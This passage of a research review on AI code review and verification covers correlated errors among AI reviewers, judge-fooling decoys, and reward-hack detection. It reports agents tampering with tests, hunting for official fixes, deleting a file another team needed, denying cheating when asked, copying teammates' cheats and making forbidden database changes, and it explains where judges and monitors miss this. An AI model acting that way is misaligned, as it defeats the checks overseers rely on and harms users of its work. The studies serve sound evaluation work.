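GPT-6 Astra beat the experts even without their designs. The other models started well below the experts, although their code would have passed a gate that only required it to be faster than PyTorch. The PyTorch versions scored 0.056, so Fable's first correct attempt was about 18 times as fast. These results look very different from those of *KernelBench-Verified*, but the models tested there had no feedback, and *D2K-BENCH* deliberately uses tasks on which experts had found large improvements.

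Checking times against hardware limits can also flag valid kernels. On the benchmark's matrix-update task, some kernels ran faster than the calculated minimum because they used a method that needed less arithmetic than the reference program. A time below that minimum is therefore a good reason to inspect a kernel, but a gate that automatically rejected such kernels could discard the best solution.

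Li, Jiang and colleagues also had an AI judge score how fully each kernel carried out the expert's design or an equally good alternative. The judge could not see the running times, so they could not influence its scores. The average score rose from 57 to 70 out of 100 when agents had the designs. Models with higher scores generally wrote faster kernels, but the relationship was loose. Opus 4.8 with the designs scored 70 and GPT-6 Astra without them scored 68, yet Astra's kernels were faster. A team could use such a judge to suggest what an agent should try next, but would still have to time the resulting kernel.

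## A vulnerability that ten AI reviewers confirmed and a test disproved

In early 2026, ten AI reviewers agreed that OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption, had a security flaw. A short test showed that the flaw did not exist. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes the mistake and the review process it led to. Agarwal ran the project alone while working a full-time job and spent about $250 on AI models in 31 days.

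False reports waste open-source maintainers' time. Agarwal cites curl, a widely used data transfer tool whose maintainers stopped paying rewards for security reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

### How the reviewers went wrong

Agarwal used more than 80 agents in the first OpenSSL campaign. Ten dedicated reviewers, including an arbiter that ran a more capable model, all confirmed the flaw, which had a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. Elsewhere the paper says that all 80 or more agents endorsed it, but the detailed account describes unanimous agreement only among the ten reviewers.

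The supposed flaw was a padding oracle. To exploit one, an attacker sends many altered copies of an encrypted message and watches how the program responds. If the program responds differently to copies that decrypt into the right format, the attacker can gradually work out the original message.

The reviewers assumed that any copy in the right format would give the program the real key to the message, but only the original does. An altered copy in the right format gives the program a wrong key, so the message fails a later check. The program then responds exactly as it does to a copy in the wrong format, so the attacker learns nothing.

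Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so the difference the attack needed was missing.

This agent had both a fresh start and a working program. Running the program settled the question, because the test would have given the same result whoever ran it, but the fresh start may have helped the agent decide to run it. Agarwal had also been looking for mistakes in the official C++ standard, where agents can only reason about the text, and partly blames that habit for not testing OpenSSL sooner.

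### A process that tries to reject each finding

The finished process has several rounds:

1. Agents search different parts of the software for possible flaws. Each agent must also explain why its own finding might not be exploitable.
2. One agent argues that the finding is real, and two others try to refute it. The refuters see only the claim, not the argument for it. The finding survives if the first agent makes a plausible case and neither refuter can disprove it from the code.
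3. Two agents argue for the finding and three against. One opponent sees the full record, one sees only the claim, and the third, a more capable model, sees a selective summary.
4. An agent tries to reproduce the flaw by running the software.
5. A critic from a different model family reviews a short summary of the finding.

A person then reviews whatever is left before reporting it. Hiding the argument from some refuters is meant to stop them from following its reasoning, as the OpenSSL reviewers may have done. The outside critic is meant to catch mistakes that models with similar training share. The paper calls the test mandatory, but a finding with a strong theoretical case can go to the outside critic before anyone has confirmed it.

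Across seven targets, the process rejected about 135 of 171 suspected security flaws, or 79%. In two later campaigns using the finished version, it rejected 25 of 30. These figures don't show how accurate the process is, because a process that rejected everything would score 100%. Nobody independently checked how many of the rejected findings were real. The findings that survived have better support, since four became entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and software maintainers accepted several other fixes.

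Little of the filtering came from the test. The first round of refutation rejected about 63% of the 171 findings, or 108, and the second rejected about 42% of the remaining 63, or 27, which already makes 135. Agarwal credits the outside critic with about five more, so the rounded figures don't quite add up, but nearly all the rejections clearly came from agents of the same model family arguing about the code.

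The test may still matter more than its small share suggests, because several reviewers have already accepted the false findings that reach it, and a busy maintainer would probably accept them too. Having reviewers argue over a finding before testing it also saves work, since reproducing a flaw can mean renting a machine and building a whole system on it.

Agarwal can't say how much each round contributes, because the process changed during the project and no campaign left out a round for comparison. Agarwal alone assigned the rejections to rounds afterwards. The choice of software also affected the results. About 15 agents found two of the four CVE flaws in libfuse, a file-system library, while more than 80 found none in Chrome, a much harder target.

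### A real flaw that every reviewer rejected

Reviewers can also agree to reject a real flaw. In lcms2, a library that handles colours in images, an agent found a calculation that could overflow, producing a result too large for the space reserved for it. The reviewers unanimously decided not to report it because they argued that an attack would need a file of at least 174 megabytes and saw no plausible way to deliver one.

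Another agent, assigned instead to look for ways to make the flaw more serious, found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough. Agarwal overruled the reviewers, and the flaw became one of the four CVE entries.

The process gives agents several chances to reject a finding but has no automatic step for reviving one, so a person has to do it. Each extra refuter raises the risk of rejecting a real flaw, just as each extra gate blocks more sound work. Agarwal suggests adding an agent that tries to confirm findings after a unanimous rejection, but has not tested the idea.

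A test can also mislead. In the campaign on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a test program wrongly seemed to confirm that the library leaked a secret value, because the program had detected its own calculation of that value. Running the program against a library known to be sound would probably have exposed the mistake.

Unanimity is some evidence that a finding is right, so Agarwal goes too far in concluding that it should not by itself raise confidence. In Kohli's experiment, nine AI judges decided whether one sentence followed from another. The majority was right 72.0% of the time overall and 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99% of the time. A team that assumed independence would therefore expect one error in 10,000 unanimous verdicts and get about 900.

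### Different models make the same mistakes

The same problem appeared in 1986, when Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. On two of their million inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

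They offered two explanations that also apply to AI reviewers. First, some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts they found hardest. Second, ordinary checks may remove the random slips and leave the subtle misconceptions that people share. If that is right, a reviewer at the end of a pipeline mostly sees faults that other reviewers tend to miss too.

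When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, one geometric mistake caused most of the problems. The specification referred to the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by agents from several companies.

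Larger studies find the same pattern in questions unrelated to programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

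The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even when the models came from different companies. Some of this may be due to errors in the answer key, because two models that both gave the right answer would then be counted as making the same mistake. Even so, a team can't assume that better reviewers will be more independent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same effect in models that judge which of two answers is better. They convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

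effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Ten open models had a correlation of about 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. (The ten were really five models, each with two different prompts.) GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so the three of them were worth

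3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges.

As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. If every added judge were as closely correlated as these three, no panel could be worth more than 1.8 independent judges.

This number measures how much separate information a panel has, not its accuracy. The three strong models had the most accurate majority vote on that set of questions, at 93.3%. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its accuracy was 91.5%. None of these experiments involved code review, so the exact correlations may not apply there. The OpenSSL case shows that AI reviewers can also share an error in code review, but one case can't show how often this happens.

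### Whether a fresh context helps

Many pipelines, like the Bun port's, assign review to an agent that has not seen the work being written, because a model may defend its own output. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output but corrected identical mistakes that appeared to be someone else's.

Song tested this directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten scripts for talks, all in Korean, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed the work under four conditions. The score, called F1, combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error:

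| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, with only the work | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The difference between the first two rows is small and not statistically significant. The paper's first version reported a significant advantage for the new session, and Agarwal cites that result in support of fresh reviewers. Song later excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been genuine output. Song also found that the new session came first in only one of the three runs.

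The clearest result is that the second review in the same session did worse than a review in a new one. The automatic scoring may have missed some correct findings, though, because it looked for Korean keywords and two-thirds of the new-session reviews in the first run were in English.

Asking a reviewer for too many findings can produce false alarms even in a fresh session. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song asked reviewers for a second round of findings. They found more real errors, up from 2.6 to 3.0 per item, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5. Song attributes this to reviewers having already found the easy errors but still having to report something. Adversarial review could similarly increase false alarms on sound code.

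One example from Agarwal's wolfSSL campaign supports using fresh reviewers. Three agents read the same specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong, and an agent with a fresh context corrected them. However, that agent also ran a more capable model, which may be why it got the order right.

### Whether a different model helps

The reviewers in the Bun port were all Claude, and a team might hope to catch more faults by using another company's model for one of them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* tested this on Song's 150 planted errors, in sessions where the reviewers saw only the work:

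| Reviews | Errors matched, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| One by each | 85 |

A second Claude review found 8 more errors, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more. But GPT-5.4 alone did as well as two Claude reviews, so it may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 52% of the errors and the mixed pair matched 57%, not a significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. If a team has one strong reviewer, adding a weak one from another company may therefore do little.

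The two models still missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, together they would have matched about 64% of the errors instead of 57%. The matching was automatic, and nobody checked it by hand.

A reviewer from another company can also raise false alarms of its own. About 9% of the false alarms in the experiment seemed to come from gaps in the outside model's knowledge, mostly complaints that a feature or tool connected with Claude did not exist. It may be worth giving the reviewer the documentation, or letting it run the code, before blocking a change over such a complaint.

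In the libfuse campaign, a critic running OpenAI's Codex found mistakes in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude agents had approved, as well as three bugs those agents had missed. Additional Claude agents did not catch these problems, which supports using a different model as the critic, although the campaign was not a controlled comparison. A model from another company does not guarantee independent errors, however. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among strong judges from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

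### A coder, a reviewer and a critic

Another approach is to have one agent check the review. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a protocol with three agents. A coder writes the program, and a reviewer looks for faults. A critic then checks whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer and critic exchange comments for up to five rounds while the code stays unchanged. When they agree, the coder edits the code and the review starts again. The process ends when both find nothing wrong on the first pass.

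Qiu and Gill tried the protocol on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every agent. They compared it with simpler arrangements and with MARS, an earlier system in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth combines their reports:

| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Coder reviews its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
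| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Adding one or two ordinary reviewers made no difference, while the coder with both a reviewer and a critic solved about ten more problems than the coder alone. Qiu and Gill credit the exchange between the reviewer and the critic. But some of the gain may come from extra revisions, because their protocol lets the coder revise the program repeatedly. The coder with one or two ordinary reviewers could revise it only once, and MARS allowed two rounds. Qiu and Gill didn't test a single reviewer with the same number of revisions.

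The protocol then did worst of four methods on SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real code changes and people's comments on them. An AI judge checks how well the agents' comments match the human ones. The protocol's reviewer and critic had an F1 score of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer and about 0.50 for the other two methods.

In one case, the reviewer approved a change, and the critic objected that it contained a bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed was real. The reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, the critic gave in, and the final review left the bug out. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning agreement without enough evidence. In another case, the reviewer listed one real bug and several doubtful concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a doubtful one of its own.

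False consensus differs from the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured, in which models made the same mistakes without seeing one another's answers. The critic, by contrast, had found the bug and then dropped it because of what another agent wrote. Keeping reviewers apart prevents false consensus, but not the mistakes they make in common when working separately.

Qiu and Gill changed the instructions so that the critic has to choose one of three responses:

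- It agrees with the review.
- It disagrees and cites code that contradicts a reported fault.
- It has a concern but can't cite contradicting code. The reviewer must then find code that either confirms the fault or rules it out.

With this rule, the score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. The result is promising, but the test wasn't fair, because Qiu and Gill wrote the rule after studying failures on this benchmark and measured it on the same 100 changes. The scoring also penalises a correct comment if no human reviewer made it.

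The rule might not have prevented the OpenSSL reviewers' mistake. They were wrong about what the code would do when it ran, so they could still have cited real code to support their claim. When a reviewer can run the program, a test result is better evidence than a quotation from the code.

On 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, the protocol raised the success rate from 71.6% to 75.2%, a gain of 18 issues, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the coder alone. On one issue, the critic noticed that a planned repair treated only the symptom of a bug in a plotting library, and the coder then fixed the cause. On another, the reviewer asked about a situation that the request had not mentioned. The critic did not reject the question, the coder added changes to handle the situation, and the result failed the hidden tests. The coder working alone had solved that issue with a smaller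 change.

### When more reviewers are worth having

One reviewer may still not be enough. Ron and colleagues found that their least reliable program failed on 10,469 of a million inputs, but no group of three programs that decided by majority vote failed on more than 419. Voting removed the faults that only one program had, but not the shared ones.

More varied panels can also help when no single reviewer is very good. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the three strong judges tested by Hossain and colleagues reached 68.0% accuracy by majority vote, while the mixed panel of strong and weak models reached 71.3%. On the easier questions, where the strong judges were right more than 90% of the time, adding weaker models made the panel less accurate.

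A team that wants to find faults also doesn't have to take a vote. It can collect everything that any reviewer reports, so adding a reviewer never reduces the number of real faults found. This produces more false alarms to check, which is manageable when a program can do the checking, as three test cases did for OpenSSL.

Testing a claim is harder when there is nothing to run. For the C++ standard, Agarwal submitted 587 small programs to several compilers, looked for cases where the compilers disagreed, and compared the results with the standard's text. This can expose an ambiguous rule or a faulty compiler without relying on an AI reviewer's opinion, but it would miss any mistake that all the compilers share.

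## Work made to fool a check: fixed rules and AI judges compared

In an agent pipeline, an agent revises its work until a check accepts it, so the result may suit the check better than the task. In *Local-First RSI*, Wang and Kong (2026) wrote decoys meant to impress an AI judge without improving the work, then tested them on both a judge and a fixed rule. In 11 attempts, the judge accepted 8 decoys and the rule accepted none.

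### Decoys that impressed the judge

Wang and Kong tested different prompts on a task that involved text, not code. A small language model had to condense long texts while keeping certain items from the originals. Their fixed rule searched each condensed text for the required items and gave a score of up to 2. It accepted a new prompt only if the scores rose by more than chance would explain. The AI judge, an open 32-billion-parameter model run on a laptop, rated the condensed texts from 0 to 10.

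One of the new prompts was a real improvement. The decoys only changed the style, by adding flattering phrases, repeating words from typical grading criteria or dressing up the format. In the first run, the scores changed as follows:

| New prompt | Change in the rule's score | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | +1.07 | −0.07 |
| Flattery | +0.13 | +3.00 |
| Grading vocabulary | −0.20 | +2.27 |
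| Formatting | 0.00 | +2.73 |

In the first run, the judge accepted all three decoys and rejected the real improvement. It did not accept the improvement in two further runs either. Across the three runs, it accepted the decoys in eight of nine attempts. It accepted neither of two new decoys, which made the texts very long or added self-praise.

The effective sample is smaller than 11 attempts, because the runs reused the same three decoys and the same real improvement. The judge was also a small model, and Wang and Kong do not claim that the result holds for the strongest models.

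The rule's perfect record is partly a result of the experiment's design, because Wang and Kong used the same rule to decide which prompts were real improvements. A prompt that fooled the rule could not have counted as a decoy. For example, a prompt that produced a meaningless list of the required items might have scored well. The experiment shows that the rule ignores style, but not that it is hard to fool.

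At first, the rule also accepted nothing for 30 rounds in a row, even though new prompts were raising the average score. One reason was that it compared all the old scores with all the new ones. Suppose a prompt raises the scores of three texts from 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 to 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0. Every text improves by 0.2, but that gain looks small next to the differences between the texts. The rule began to accept improvements after Wang and Kong changed it to compare each text's new score with its old one and used finer-grained scores.

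### Where AI judges did better than hidden tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) viewed AI judges much more favourably in *EvilGenie*. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests, which made cheating easy. They looked for cheating with hidden tests, a program that detected changes to the test files, and AI judges that read the problem and the finished code. A person reviewed the solutions that any of these methods flagged.

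On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 missed no known cheating and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 made no known mistakes. Nine other problems had faulty tests, some of which accepted only one of several correct answers. On these nine, GPT-5 missed two cases of cheating and raised two false alarms, though most of these cases were debatable. The faulty tests also seemed to cause more cheating, since Codex cheated on four of the nine problems but only one of the other 145.

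Hidden tests were less reliable at identifying cheating. Of the fourteen solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven involved cheating, three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more solutions with shortcuts passed both the visible and hidden tests. The program that monitored the test files also raised false alarms, because Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed.

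A pipeline gate, however, should block faulty code whatever the agent intended, so the four honest failures are not false alarms in that setting. The judge is most useful when code passes every test for the wrong reason.

The favourable result also rests on only 12 cases of cheating. Each solution was a short program, and the agents had no particular reason to hide anything from a judge. Nobody reviewed most of the solutions that every method had passed, so some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

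### Cheating that is harder to see

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a harder test called TRACE. It contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging 26 messages each, and the agent cheats in 268 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, with instructions to make the cheating subtle, and three engineers checked them.

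The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it read one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. This score is the average of the F1 scores for honest and cheating conversations. The paper incorrectly describes the second result as detecting 63% of the cheating. A judge that called every conversation honest would score about 33%, so 45% is poor. Opus 4.5 never accused an honest agent but missed much of the cheating.

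The judges were fairly good at recognising mechanical tricks, such as changes to the tests. They were much worse at recognising cheating that required understanding the context, such as an agent using information it should not have had. They also tended to excuse cheating if the user in the conversation had accepted the work or the agent had openly described what it did. This is a reason to give a reviewer the code without the conversation that produced it, as in the Bun port, although some kinds of cheating are visible only in the conversation.

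Newer detection rates are higher, but they come from a different method. *hacktrace* (2026) tests detectors trained to recognise cheating while a model is writing code, whereas a judge reads the finished work. Six detectors found 76% to 96% of the cheating at the looser of two alarm thresholds, and 17% to 86% at the stricter one. GPT-5.4 sorted the runs into categories of honest and dishonest behaviour, so its mistakes could affect these figures.

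Asking the agent about its own work is not a reliable alternative. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked. Self-critique also gave erratic results in the GPU kernel experiment.

### How often current agents cheat

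The security startup Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

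The rates vary enormously. Those for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
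| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and may be quite different in a company's own pipeline, but differences this large between models would change how useful a judge is. Gabor and colleagues cite results from the evaluation organisation METR, in which a judge missed 16.7% of cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. If a judge with those error rates read 1,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of cheating, it would catch about 7 of 8 cheats and raise 46 false alarms, so most of its flags would be wrong. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, it would raise only 17 false alarms but miss 105 cheats.

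Some cheating leaves no trace in the finished work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui cut off the internet and removed later versions of each project so the agents could not find the official fix. The agents still looked for it on 18 of the 20 tasks. Some searched the project's history for later changes, and others went on to search the rest of the machine. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which met the criteria for this behavior on one task, where inspecting the installed software was a normal part of the work.

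Gui counted attempts, none of which could succeed, and tested no GPT models. Some searches may have been innocent, since engineers can have good reasons to look at installed software on other tasks too. The agents also could not edit the code, so they could do little except read and search. In both runs that Gui describes in detail, the agent found nothing and then worked out its own answer. A test or judge that examined only that answer would not have detected the earlier attempt.

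A monitor that examines the agent's commands can catch such attempts. The Qwen team describes one in *The Verification Horizon*. It searches the record of each run for suspicious patterns, such as looking up an existing fix, and the team used it to penalise a model for cheating during training. An AI reviewer also examined samples of new runs so that the team could add any new tricks to the list. The averages over three coding benchmarks were:

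| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a flag | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A team that looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the monitor also produced the flags in the table, so any cheating it could not detect would count as an honest pass.

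### A rejected cheat can still spread

A gate's decision can also affect agents other than the one that did the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

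In other experiments, Vaid changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", and most still copied one labeled "rejected". When the rejection came from an AI reviewer, 34% cheated.

Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That seems too strong for the AI reviewer, since 34% is far below 94%, although the two figures may come from different experiments. It is still a bad result for a gate, because a third of the agents cheated even after the reviewer rejected work that used a shortcut, possibly because they learned from that work that the shortcut existed.

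Agents kept cheating when they moved to a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

When the instructions made passing the visible tests enough for acceptance, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when there were no earlier submissions to copy. A pipeline may therefore do better to ask for a correct program than for one that passes the tests. It should also keep rejected work out of the record that other agents read, and instead give the agent that wrote it a short explanation. Vaid's results suggest these changes are sensible, but don't show how much cheating they would prevent.

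### Polite conversations and forbidden changes

Work can mislead a judge even when nobody designed it to. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares four ways of checking agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline or a shop. The agents can change the company's database, and a written policy limits what they may do. In one case, an agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the AI judge passed it.

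Im ran 2,160 conversations and scored each one in these ways:

- Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- An AI judge reads the conversation and the record of the agent's actions.
- A second version of the judge also reads the company's policy.
- A boundary check compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one.

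The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged the same conversation twice, but it agreed with native scoring only 56.2% of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed. Getting the same answer from a repeated review is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. They found 11 in which the agent had made a change that it should not have made, and 55 in which it had done everything correctly:

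| Check | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary check | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy made almost no difference to the weaker judge. With it, the stronger judge caught every forbidden change but also failed most of the correct conversations. Im concludes that the policy made the stronger judge stricter but no better at telling good work from bad.

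The boundary check's perfect result follows from how Im defined the group. A conversation belonged to it only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is what the check detects. On a broader set of 53 wrong decisions about database changes, the check caught 24. In most of the other 29, the agent was right to make a change but got the details or timing wrong. Native scoring caught 40 of the 53, but it needs the full answer key, which a company rarely has.

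The boundary check needs only one fact about each task, which a company could often supply in advance. In a coding pipeline, a similar rule could block any change to the test files unless the task called for one. The rule would not show whether the permitted changes were correct.

### When the gate causes the failure

Im also tested gates that acted before each database change. GPT-4.1-mini examined the evidence and approved or rejected the change. In the mildest version, the system recorded a rejection but made the change anyway. In the next, the agent could revise its plan twice, but its last plan went ahead even if GPT-4.1-mini rejected it. Only the strictest version blocked the rejected change and ended the conversation.

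Without gates, 11.1% of conversations contained a forbidden change, and adding gates did not significantly reduce that share. For GPT-4.1 in the shop, the strictest version of the gates may have done harm. In 17 pairs of matching conversations, the agent chose correctly whether to change the database only when there were no gates, and in four pairs it chose correctly only when there were gates. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Im could not rule out chance as the cause of this difference.

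Im traced two of the shop's failures to the program that prepared the evidence. It kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, a customer made a valid request to modify an order, but the order's status appeared at character 950 of a database reply, so the verifier never received it. The verifier rejected the request five times because nobody had confirmed the status, and the system ended the conversation.

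In the other case, the evidence was too long, so the program cut it from 20 messages to 8. This removed the step where the customer proved their identity. The verifier objected, and the agent gave up on a valid cancellation and return. The AI judge passed both failed conversations.

In both cases the verifier's objection was correct given its input, and the fault was in ordinary code that a simple test could have covered. Database replies in the shop were longer than 800 characters 59.4% of the time, so testing a few valid requests with long replies would probably have exposed the fault. Im did not fix the program and repeat the experiment, so it is unclear how many of the failures the fault caused.

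### What gets past each kind of check

*The Verification Horizon* compares checks on scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A scalable check is practical to run very often, a faithful one captures what the user wants, and a robust one still works when a model tries to exploit it. According to the paper, tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are scalable and more faithful but easier to exploit, and human experts are faithful and robust but too slow to check everything.

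The comparison is useful but a little too neat. The lookup-table compiler showed that tests can be easy to exploit, and the judges on tau2-bench were not very faithful. It is more practical to ask what information a check uses, because that determines much of what it can miss:

| Check | What it examines | Faulty work that can pass | Sound work it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and similar rules | Results on chosen cases | Code that fits only those cases | Correct answers that a faulty test does not allow |
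| Boundary check | Whether the agent made a change | A permitted change with the wrong details | Valid changes that nobody listed in advance |
| AI judge | Finished work or a conversation | Polished work, or work that a user has already accepted | Correct work, if the judge is too strict or lacks evidence |
| Monitor | The agent's actions | Cheating that matches no known pattern | Honest searches that resemble cheating |

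Giving a judge different information can make it harder to fool. The Qwen team used AI judges to score web pages while training a model to build them. When the judges saw only code and still images, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then had a program click, scroll and type on each page, and gave the judge the recordings along with the code. Code length stayed stable, and the model did better on test tasks than with either of the other judges.

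## AI review of code changes inside companies

A company that uses an AI reviewer on its own code has no list of planted faults to check the results against. It can easily count the reviewer's comments, but it usually learns of a missed fault only when something breaks. The firms that publish results often also sell the tools. A company can get better evidence by running the reviewer on old changes that caused trouble to see whether it flags them.

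### Datadog's replay of past incidents

Datadog sells software for monitoring other companies' computer systems. Its engineers propose nearly 10,000 code changes a week, according to Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a trial in one of Datadog's largest code repositories, where the agent Codex commented on every proposed change. Engineers gave the comments a thumbs up or down. People continued to review the changes, and OpenAI doesn't mention the comments blocking a merge.

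Datadog then tested Codex on past incidents:

1. The team reconstructed code changes that had contributed to real incidents.
2. Codex reviewed each one as if it were new.
3. The engineers responsible for each incident judged whether Codex's comments would have made a difference.

They said yes in more than ten cases, or about 22%, which implies the team examined around 50 incidents. All these changes had already passed code review, so the figure estimates what Codex adds to the existing process, which is more useful to a company than the number of faults Codex finds by itself.

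However, the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which can make a vague warning look decisive. The replay also included only changes that had caused trouble, so it doesn't measure how often Codex flags sound ones. OpenAI says that Codex did better than the other tools Datadog tried, but doesn't name them or give their scores.

False alarms can take up a lot of engineers' time at this scale. If a reviewer made a mistaken comment on 5% of 10,000 changes a week, and each took an engineer five minutes to dismiss, the total would be about 42 hours a week, roughly one full-time job. Datadog's engineers had ignored earlier AI tools because the comments were too shallow or too frequent.

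One remedy is to give the reviewer a narrower job. AAIF, an open-source foundation for AI agents, describes one such reviewer at Datadog in an article that also promotes a conference. The reviewer looks only for reliability risks, such as a missing timeout, which can leave a program waiting indefinitely for a reply. Another risk is a rush of requests that overloads a database because the stored answers that normally reduce its load are missing. The reviewer must verify each concern before reporting it and point to the exact line. Datadog says its separate reviewer, BewAIre, looks for malicious changes and directs people to the parts that most need their judgment.

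Neither reviewer is likely to flag a bug that starts a discount at 101 units instead of 100, so a company that narrows its AI reviewers this way still needs other checks for ordinary mistakes.

### Real bugs that the original reviewers missed

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to public projects. For each bug that developers had fixed, it uses the project's version history to find the last change to the faulty lines before the fix. The AI reviewer sees that earlier change and has to notice the bug. The main test contains 174 such changes from 11 Python projects.

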